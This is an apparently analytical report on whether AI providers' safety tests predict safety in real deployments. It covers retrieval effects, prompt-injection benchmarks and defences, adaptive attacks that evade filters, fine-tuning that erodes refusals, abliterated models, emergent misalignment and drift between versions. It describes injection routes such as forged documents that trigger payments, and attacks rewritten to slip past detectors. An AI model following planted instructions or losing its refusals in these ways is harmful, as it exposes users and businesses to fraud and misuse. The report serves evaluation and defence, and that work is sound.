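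The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers defined "harmless" differently. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as harmless unless two models both flagged it, so an ordinary fact that happened to answer the question could have passed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the article with the answer. They also tested newer models, which may have had better safety training.

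Refusals explain part of the apparent safety in the random condition. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because its documents do not contain the answer, and many scoring methods count both as safe. The second kind of refusal grew more common as the documents became less relevant, but it offers poor protection because it disappears as soon as someone adds a document that contains the answer.

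The judges agreed only moderately, with pairs scoring between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and another flagged 16.2%. But when averaged over many responses, all three judges' ratings showed the same trends. The finding that a model got worse is therefore much more reliable than an exact rate such as 9.2%, which depends a good deal on the judge.

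Phi was the safest model and Llama the second safest both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third place to last when documents were added. With five models and a single run, the experiment is too small to show how often such a reversal happens. It does show that a developer who picks a model by its score without documents can end up with one that ranks lower once it has them.

These results are mildly good news for the insurer about the first hazard on its list. If a customer asks the claims assistant how to make a poison, the search will return clauses about burst pipes, which is close to the random condition. A pesticide supplier's assistant, with toxicology sheets in its library, would be closer to the condition in which the documents contain the answer. The provider tests the model without documents, so both companies get the same number despite this difference.

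Either company could run its own comparison, but it may need permission first. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### The model's share of an agent's security

When an assistant has tools, a customer can upload a forged letter to try to make it act. Whether it does depends on the model, the prompt, the documents and the payment software together. Developers comparing models need a way to separate the model's contribution from the rest.

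*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark that tests how well language models resist attacks when they run inside agents. The researchers come mainly from Lakera, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model has no memory between calls, so at every step the agent's software must send it the instructions, conversation, documents and tool descriptions it needs. A tester can therefore record what the software would send the model at the moment when an attack would arrive, give the same input to any model, and score the reply from 0 to 1 by how far it serves the attacker. Bazinska and colleagues call this recorded moment a threat snapshot. Testers don't have to rebuild the whole agent, and faults in the surrounding software cannot affect the score.

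The benchmark has ten applications, each with three levels of defence. The first level has a minimal system prompt. The second has a stricter prompt and, where relevant, more harmless data. The third adds to the first a check in which the same model judges the exchange. To get realistic attacks, the researchers turned the applications into a game. Its 947 recruited players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 worked, and the researchers kept the 210 that worked best across seven models. They then tested 34 models, sending 21 attacks to each of the 30 snapshots and repeating each one five times. A model's vulnerability score is the average over all of these replies:

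V = (1/30) Σ over snapshots [ (1/21) Σ over attacks [ (1/5) Σ over repeats of the score ] ]

In the first section's formula for the probability of harm, b3 estimates only the middle factor, the chance that the model gives way.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, was also the best at each of the three levels of defence. The best and worst models kept their ranks when the researchers made the system prompt stricter. A developer can therefore choose a model first and write the prompt later without much fear that the choice will turn out wrong.

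The models' ranking did change with the kind of task. Bazinska and colleagues distinguish six kinds, according to whether the attack comes from the user or from material the agent reads, and whether it targets the agent's words, tools, confidential instructions or ability to work. A model's overall score doesn't show how it ranks on each of the six. The insurer should care most about attacks in which a document triggers a tool, because that is how a forged letter would produce a payment. A model that is excellent at keeping its system prompt secret may be mediocre at resisting these attacks.

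A model's security also depends partly on settings the developer controls. Most models resisted attacks better when they reasoned before answering, though the smallest ones got worse. Larger models were not generally more secure than smaller ones from the same family. Closed and open-weight models are harder to compare, because the closed models were hosted with any filters their providers run, while the open-weight models had none.

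The attacks are also biased. Players practised on seven models from 2025 and earlier, and the researchers kept the attacks with the highest average scores against them. Models released later, including the winner, faced attacks that nobody had designed for them. Bazinska and colleagues checked whether a different selection would change the ranking and found it robust, with the attacks' quality mattering most. But the selection had a large effect on the scores. The 210 chosen attacks averaged 0.56 across models, while the weaker set that the researchers released to the public averaged 0.18, so the same models look three times as vulnerable under the chosen set.

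### What the system cards report

Providers now publish prompt-injection results for several kinds of use. The figures below come from the providers' system cards, some as reported by The Decoder and VentureBeat. Gray Swan is an outside firm that tests how well models resist attacks.

| Model | Use and test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hidden instructions in outside material | Average per try | 0.21% |
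| GPT-6 Astra | A user tries to override the developer's instructions | Average per try | 0.01% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 1,804 known attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 coding scenarios, automated attacker trained on them | 200 per scenario | 78% of scenarios; 45% with detectors |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
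| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating software through its graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |

Models have improved quickly. In OpenAI's test, the failure rate for hidden instructions was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell by a factor of 18 with the next model, Astra. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Every developer who moves to the newer model benefits without doing any other work.

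The numbers are much harder to use as estimates for a particular application. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of its coding tests but in most of its graphical-interface tests. Fable 5.1, a later model, appears far less resistant to attack than Opus 4.6 in coding tests. The likely reason is a better attacker, which had trained on the test scenarios, rather than a weaker model. A developer who compared the two coding results without knowing this would draw the wrong conclusion about which model to buy.

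Even the ranking of models changes from one use to another. At its release, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it ranked between two older Claude models on tests of coding and computer use.

About a fifth of the attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface still failed after 200 tries, even though a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time on average. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance, practically every attack would have succeeded by then. Some situations must therefore resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. An average combines the two, so the developer needs to know which kind its application creates.

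OpenAI's low figure for Astra has a similar limit. If the insurer receives 500 forged letters in a year and each has an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9979⁵⁰⁰, or about 65%. But OpenAI's test attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra has already been trained against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* noted about the previous model that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

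Google optimises its attacks against the system under test because, as *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains, weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. It then tests each attack on many different conversations, since a real attacker would not know what the user had been discussing. This makes the result more general, but the conversations are still Google's and not the insurer's. Google DeepMind does not expect the model alone to provide robustness. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its view that robustness needs "defenses imposed at each layer of an AI system stack", including the application.

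Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. It measured the model alone, the model with the original safeguards, and the model with improved safeguards separately. For anyone building a browser agent on the same model, the score for the model alone is the right starting point.

### Defences built around the model

Some researchers have tried to make the choice of model matter less by putting a defence between the model and its tools. Two such systems from 2026 kept the attack success rate near zero across a range of models.

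*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call before it runs. It translates the call into a general type of action, such as sending an email, and looks up what must be true before that action may happen. It then allows the call, holds it until the agent has established a missing fact, or forbids it. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to a colleague named Dora, and a forged email contains a false address labelled as already verified. SecureGARD does not rely on that label. It holds the call while the agent looks up Dora in the contact list, then blocks the message because the addresses don't match. The final decision follows fixed rules, so persuasive wording cannot change it.

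Xiong and colleagues tested the SecureGARD defence on three collections of simulated agent tasks. One of them, AgentDojo, is the standard benchmark in this field and covers office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 27% to 50% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 2% to 11% of the time against Qwen3.8-Flash. With SecureGARD, no attacks succeeded against either model on any of the three collections, and none succeeded against any of the five models tested on AgentDojo.

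Xiong and colleagues say that zero observed successes are no guarantee. AgentDojo supplied 477 different attacked cases, and zero successes in 477 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. In 26 of those cases, an action that served the attacker's aim got through, though none of these actions achieved it. The system had also learned some of its rules from AgentDojo tasks, and the reported results appear to include those tasks. The other two collections provide cleaner evidence because the researchers froze the rules before running those tests.

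The defence also made the models much less useful. On AgentDyn, the collection with the most changeable environments, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its ordinary tasks without the defence and 20.0% with it. Qwen3.8-Flash's completion rate fell from 73.3% to 26.7%.

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that scans incoming text, first with simple rules that look for known patterns and then with a language model that examines whatever the rules let through. The researchers ran the same coding agent with nine models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several Chinese models. With the defence in place, the attack success rate was 3.3% at worst and 0.0% for five of the nine. This comparison does not include undefended rates, so it does not show how many of the models would have resisted the attacks without help. The researchers also changed the model in the agent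 and the scanner together, so the results do not show whether a weak model is safe behind a strong scanner.

CAITLYN's false alarms depended heavily on the setting. It blocked no legitimate AgentDojo tasks, but it wrongly flagged 12.9% to 19.4% of harmless cases on a benchmark in which the agent asks users clarifying questions.

Some application-level defences do not even out the differences between models. Xiong and colleagues' comparison also included Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls through programmable permissions. With Progent in place, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded 10.3% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 2.5% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

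### Did the attackers adapt?

A benchmark usually contains a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can see what the defence blocks and try something else, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained to resist injections, while an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

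Later work found that other defences also stop fixed attacks better than adaptive ones, though the results were less extreme. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested new, automatically generated attacks on five models. PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, had stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% of the new ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that performed best against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones on a small Qwen model.

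SecureGARD's zeros come from the benchmarks' official attacks. Xiong and colleagues did not report testing it against an attacker who adapted to the defence, so its resistance to such an attacker is unknown.

Liang and colleagues also tested CAITLYN on newer and adaptive attacks, where it did far worse. They wrote attacks using techniques that the defence had not seen, such as hiding a false contact address in an otherwise genuine supplier record. These succeeded 77.0% to 79.5% of the time across three agents, about as often as with no defence. CAITLYN can write new rules from attacks it has missed, and after an update the success rate fell to about 39%. But it had learned from its failures on these same attacks, so the drop may overstate its improvement. In a stricter text-only test, where the researchers held some attacks back from its learning, the share that CAITLYN detected rose only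 from 16% to 30%.

The researchers then let an attacker read the new rules and try up to five times to rewrite each of 113 attacks that the updated system had blocked. The attacker could not rewrite 50 of them, because they had to contain a specific target, such as an address, that the rules recognised. Of the other 63, the attacker got 38 through. One more update stopped all 38, and false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. A developer who relies on such a defence needs it to be updated continually, and its security depends on how soon someone notices the first successful attack.

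Progent has resisted adaptive attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested it with a hand-written adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. *AutoDojo* independently reached a similar result. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on its GPT-4o-mini agent, Progent was the only one against which the new attacks were no more successful than the fixed ones. Progent limits which actions the agent may take, so an attacker gains little by finding more persuasive wording. The insurer's payment limits are useful for the same reason. But the failure of a single hand-written attack is modest evidence, and the defence also reduced the share of Slack tasks the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

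Failed attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist injections, reports an automated adaptive attack that in most cases never got the first success it needed to learn from. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of robustness, and claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

*AttriGuard* (2026) shows most clearly which attacks still get through a good defence. Its system tries to determine whether the user's request or some outside text caused each tool call. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.56% of the time with a Gemini model and 9.84% with a Llama model, and larger attack budgets did not help. In every successful attack, the attacker's goal looked like a plausible step in the user's own task. This is a problem for the insurer, because its customers ask the assistant to pay their claims and an attacker can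 use a forged letter to request the same thing. A defence that looks for actions that don't fit the task may therefore miss a fraudulent payment.

### Rankings and failure rates

A developer might use a provider's test to predict how models will rank in an application, or how often a model will fail there. Predicting the ranking assumes that if model A did better than model B in the test, it will also do better in the application. Predicting the failure rate requires a much stronger assumption, that if attacks succeeded against A 1% of the time in the test, they will succeed about 1% of the time in the application.

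The ranking of models in a provider's test carries over to an application if the models that fail less often in the test also fail less often in the application. A model's failure rate carries over only if it is similar in both, or if a known formula converts one rate to the other. With such a formula, a developer could adjust a published score for the effect of adding documents. No single formula would be accurate in the setting An and colleagues studied, because three models with the same 0.3% failure rate in the test had rates from 1.0% to 9.2% in the application.

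The application can change the attack success rate just as much. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 58% of attacks on the same undefended model succeeded in the Slack tasks, 19% in banking and none in office work. If the insurer received 1,000 forged letters a year, each requesting €500, its expected loss would be €290,000 at the Slack rate, €95,000 at the banking rate and nothing at the office-work rate. The average of the three rates, about 26%, would give the wrong expected loss in every case.

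The insurer needs to know the failure rate for only some decisions. To choose between two models, it only needs to know which is likely to fail less often, and a ranking from a provider or independent tester is good evidence of that. It should prefer a ranking based on tasks like its own and ignore small gaps. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 2.0%, 2.6% and 2.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 tries, and differences that small could easily reverse in a claims office. But to decide whether the assistant may pay €500 without a signature, the insurer has to know roughly how much money it would lose, which depends on the failure rate. A ranking isn't enough for that, since even the best of 34 models may fail too often.

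The insurer also needs to know how often attacks succeed to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Provider tests can help it narrow down which models to test, but it has to measure that rate on its own assistant, with its own documents and payment tool, using attacks adapted to its defences.

A strong defence in the application can also make the models' security ranking irrelevant. With SecureGARD in place, all five models had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but they completed anywhere from 23.4% to 61.4% of ordinary tasks. If that result held against adaptive attackers, the insurer could stop comparing models by their resistance to injection and choose the one that handles the most claims correctly.

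## What happens to tested safety when the model itself is changed?

Adding documents and tools doesn't change a model's weights, but many developers change the weights too. They fine-tune the model on their own examples, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge its weights with another model's. Providers also change the weights whenever they put a new version behind the same interface. After any of these changes, users are no longer using the model that the provider tested, even though the developer rarely becomes a model provider legally.

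In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training a model on a few malicious examples, or even on ordinary harmless ones, could make it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list later work in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 and removed a closed model's protections through its provider's own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of a base model does not carry over to models made from it. They report no new measurements, but several other teams have measured how much safety changes.

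### How much does fine-tuning change?

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four harmless tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes/no questions. Each run used 9,000 examples. They then gave every model harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and measured the share it fulfilled. They also tested a repair, an adapter that adds safety-related changes to the fine-tuned weights. The table shows this share, averaged over tasks and benchmarks.

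| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the SafeGene adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Attack success rose in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest rise, from 28.6% to 53.3%, came from training Qwen3-1.7B on film reviews, which are unrelated to harmful requests. Attack success fell slightly for GLM-4 after the news and yes/no tasks, and for Llama-3 after the yes/no task.

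As in the RAG experiments, the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. A different AI judge scored a sample of the Qwen2.5-7B answers and counted 56 successful attacks before fine-tuning, 80 after, and 11 with the adapter. But 80 successes in 2,400 answers is about 3%, while the main judge's figure for the same model was 43%.

How much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the versions were made with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA on seven of the models,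 general collections of instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the share of harmful requests fulfilled by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the share rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems.

An insurer that trains a model to write free-form replies to customers is therefore taking a bigger risk than one that trains it to sort claims. But training a model to sort claims is not reliably safe, since Wang and colleagues' models got worse after training on tasks that were also narrow. Wang and colleagues used more than five times as many examples as Cao and colleagues, which may partly explain the decline.

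In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general instruction set. Their results, too, varied with the amount and method of training.

| Training | Attack success with 100 examples | With 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% |

A developer who tried LoRA on 100 examples and found no damage could easily be wrong about the full run. Training all the weights did broader damage, cutting the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a careful developer would probably have noticed that. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled differed by up to 26 percentage points.

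### Models that other people have already modified

Many developers download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested published derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The average attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 44.2% for the original Llama chat model to 49.1% for its derivatives. For Qwen, it fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. The average for the Llama derivatives includes the raw model from before chat training, which is not really a derivative. Excluding it reduces the average rise from 4.9 points to 3.1, and a similar rise in help with cyberattacks from 4.8 points to 0.6.

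These averages hide large differences. In the table, a plus sign means that the derivative is worse than the original.

| Derivative | Harmful requests fulfilled (points) | Cyber misuse (points) | Innocent requests refused (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: Aegis-SFT-DPO | +14.2 | +29.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama: Abliterated | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| Llama: Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen: Sushi-Coder | +13.5 | +15.8 | +9.0 |
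| Qwen: hh_harmful | +2.7 | −2.9 | +18.6 |
| Qwen: Qwen3-1.7B-FC | −18.5 | −8.2 | +29.7 |

The derivative Vikhr-Instruct was safer than its original without refusing many more innocent requests, but it scored about a third lower on knowledge and reasoning tests (11.5 out of 100, compared with 16.9). Qwen3-1.7B-FC would rank first of the six on a test containing only harmful requests, but its improvement is less welcome because it also refused far more innocent ones.

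Oddly, a coding model lost more safety than Abliterated, whose makers set out to remove refusals. One reason for caution is that all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, so the results may not hold under a developer's own prompt.

Medical models vary in the same way. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, two medical fine-tunes of Qwen3 scored lower than the originals. The smaller model scored 4.50 against 5.60, and the larger scored 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical family was consistently safer than the models it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical training doesn't always reduce safety, but a hospital can't tell from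 a model's label whether it did.

Some apparent changes in safety are measurement errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and its rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. The model had learned to answer everything with a single letter, and the AI judge often labelled those letters unsafe. When they trained the same model on three other tasks instead, its rate fell to between 5% and 14%. A Llama model trained on maths problems scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

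### Why does harmless training weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning might remove a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might leave that ability intact but make the model refuse harmful requests less often. Cao and colleagues tested which happens by using probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained each probe on the original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

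At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the model starts its answer, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. The more often a model had come to fulfil harmful requests, the less clearly the probe separated harmful from harmless requests at this later point. The probes' success at the end of the request is strong evidence against forgetting in models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, a probe only shows what information is present, and the model may not use it.

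Guo and colleagues came closer to showing a cause. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, its preference for refusing over complying almost fully returned. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, without retraining. Both results suggest that safety training mainly connects recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, and that further training easily disturbs this connection.

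An older explanation is that particular training examples pull the weights in a direction opposed to safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so avoiding conflict reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other proposals: that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned in their much larger initial training. These explanations could all be true, but none has been settled for the largest commercial models, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

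### Narrow training that spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their most telling control, in which they presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

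One explanation is that the training strengthens a "bad character" the model had already learned to imitate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, researchers identified a few directions in the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. These interventions support the explanation better than a correlation would, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that such explanations rely too heavily on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similar the training examples and the later questions are to each other, as measured with the original model.

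*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour appears more on some questions than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict where. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

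The effect is real, but researchers still dispute its cause and typical size. An insurer should worry most if its old letters contain a consistent fault, such as staff misleading customers about their cover. A model trained on them might carry that fault into other subjects, so the insurer should also test it on subjects that never appear in the letters.

### Can safeguards survive the change?

A provider does not make a model's safeguards harder to remove just by adding safety training before release. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 extra safety examples, which cut the success rate of attacks from 6.2% to zero. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time, more often than on the model without the extra training. For a version trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, the rate rose from zero to only 59.6% after fine-tuning,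 but that version had lost 5.6 points on the general knowledge test before any fine-tuning.

Other researchers design models to resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering because earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that nobody could compare their defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the harmful knowledge in the model. A provider's claim of tamper resistance is therefore encouraging, but developers still need to test the model after fine-tuning it.

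Developers can also limit the damage to safety while they train. One method, SafeLoRA, adjusts LoRA's changes to the weights so that they stay closer to the direction of the original safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on a Llama-8B model trained on maths problems. The safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. A version chosen for accuracy lowered accuracy by less than a point and still reduced harmful answers to 3.2%. For a Qwen model trained on science questions, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse.

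### Repairs after fine-tuning

SafeGene's adapter is meant to work on any fine-tuned model from the same family. Wang and colleagues build it by comparing a safe model with a deliberately weakened copy and storing the difference. Attaching it to a new model only requires adjusting its strength in each layer, using a small amount of safety data. Average task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The adapter reduced GLM-4's attack success rate to well below its original level, but Qwen3-1.7B recovered only about two thirds of the safety it had lost. The tests used single text requests, without tools or long conversations. Wang and colleagues also advise checking for excessive refusals, because the benchmarks contain only harmful requests.

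Merging can also help repair a model's safety. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on two benchmarks, SafeMERGE, which blends safety-trained weights into selected layers, cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 47.5% to 37.8% with no loss of accuracy. SafeGene cut it to 33.8%.

Han and Takahashi's patch, the Safety Direction Adapter, needs no training. They calculate the direction in which the original model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, then strengthen that direction in the weights of each derivative. They compared the patch with two earlier methods on the Llama derivatives.

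| Repair | Harmful requests fulfilled (points) | Innocent requests refused (points) | Knowledge and reasoning score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | −5.8 | +13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | −5.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | −8.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |

The adapter lowered the average attack success rate on the Llama derivatives to 40.7%, below the original model's 44.2%. On the Qwen derivatives, the rate fell from 35.3% to 31.8%. But three of the eight Llama models became worse overall, and on derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter raised refusals of innocent requests by 7.6 points. The researchers calculated the direction from the same benchmarks they used for testing, though with different prompts, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They did not test the patch against attackers who adapt to it, and they recommend measuring each patched model before a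 high-risk release.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar patch for medical, legal and financial models. It acts mainly on inputs that resemble harmful ones, to avoid disrupting normal use. In a preliminary test on a medical model, a simpler version of the patch reduced an automated jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%. The unpatched model had refused every plain harmful request, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the weakness.

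A little more safety training may be the easiest repair. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General abilities mostly held, though one model lost 10.6 points on yes/no questions. Because the earlier zero results were misleading, a developer should treat the new zero as a starting point and repeat the repair after every later round of fine-tuning.

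### Screening by the provider

When a developer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider runs the training and can inspect the job. *Surgery* (2026) argues that this makes the provider completely responsible for the resulting model's safety. It also assumes that the provider cannot separate harmful examples from harmless ones in a customer's data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work in which malicious training data looked innocent when each example was viewed on its own. A filter that caught every harmful example would still let the film reviews through, because they are harmless.

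Providers therefore learn more by testing the finished model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that has access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent checks whether the new model still refuses harmful requests, whether it gives harmful answers to innocent ones, and whether any misbehaviour spreads across subjects. These checks could catch accidental damage as well as sabotage.

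Screening does not change the abilities of a model it accepts, but a false alarm could block a legitimate fine-tuning job, such as training on a pesticide supplier's toxicology sheets. The auditing agent also judges by AI companies' safety policies, which do not cover product-specific facts, such as whether an insurance policy pays for water damage. Developers who fine-tune downloaded weights on their own machines get no screening.

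### Compression

Developers compress models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, or by pruning, which removes weights or whole layers. Quantization can weaken or strengthen refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote it after 4-bit quantization. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression sometimes strengthens refusals and that moderate 4-bit quantization can preserve or improve a model's trustworthiness.

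Pruning looks riskier than quantization. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing layers cut the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 66–97%, depending on the model family, to 29–51%. Retraining can restore refusals, but the result depends on the training examples. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of innocent ones. Retraining with safety examples brought back both kinds of refusal, while a method that used no safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of innocent ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that 4-bit quantization preserved refusals better than pruning, which caused a sharp breakdown somewhere between 30% and 50% of weights removed.

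Pruning can also improve safety if that is its purpose. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights linked to unsafe output from two Mistral models without safety training, and their rates of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% and 15.8% to about 4%. A developer who prunes only to save memory shouldn't expect the same result.

### New versions behind the same interface

New versions are often safer, but not reliably so. OpenAI's failure rate for hidden instructions fell by a factor of 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But when *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, the newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four.

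The effect also depends on the application. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that between two generations of GPT models, attack success fell by 4% for text but rose by 18% for prompts that included images. That update would have made a text-only assistant harder to attack, but it might have made an assistant that reads photographed repair bills more vulnerable.

Behaviour can also appear to change when the version name stays the same. In the small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without notice, but a model's answers vary anyway, so a single failure is not enough to show that it changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples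 from the same model, treats any difference between them as noise, and counts only a larger difference as evidence of change.

*RADE* (2026) recommends running every update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of new ones. It measures drift as the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request x:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces, such as answering, refusing or approving a payment. Suppose the insurer runs 500 old claims through its current assistant twice, and the outcomes differ in 10. If the new version differs from the old in 40, D is 8%, and only about a quarter of that would be due to chance. The insurer should read the changed cases, since some may be improvements. It also has to check the content of the answers, because D doesn't count cases where both versions answer but the new one gets water damage wrong.

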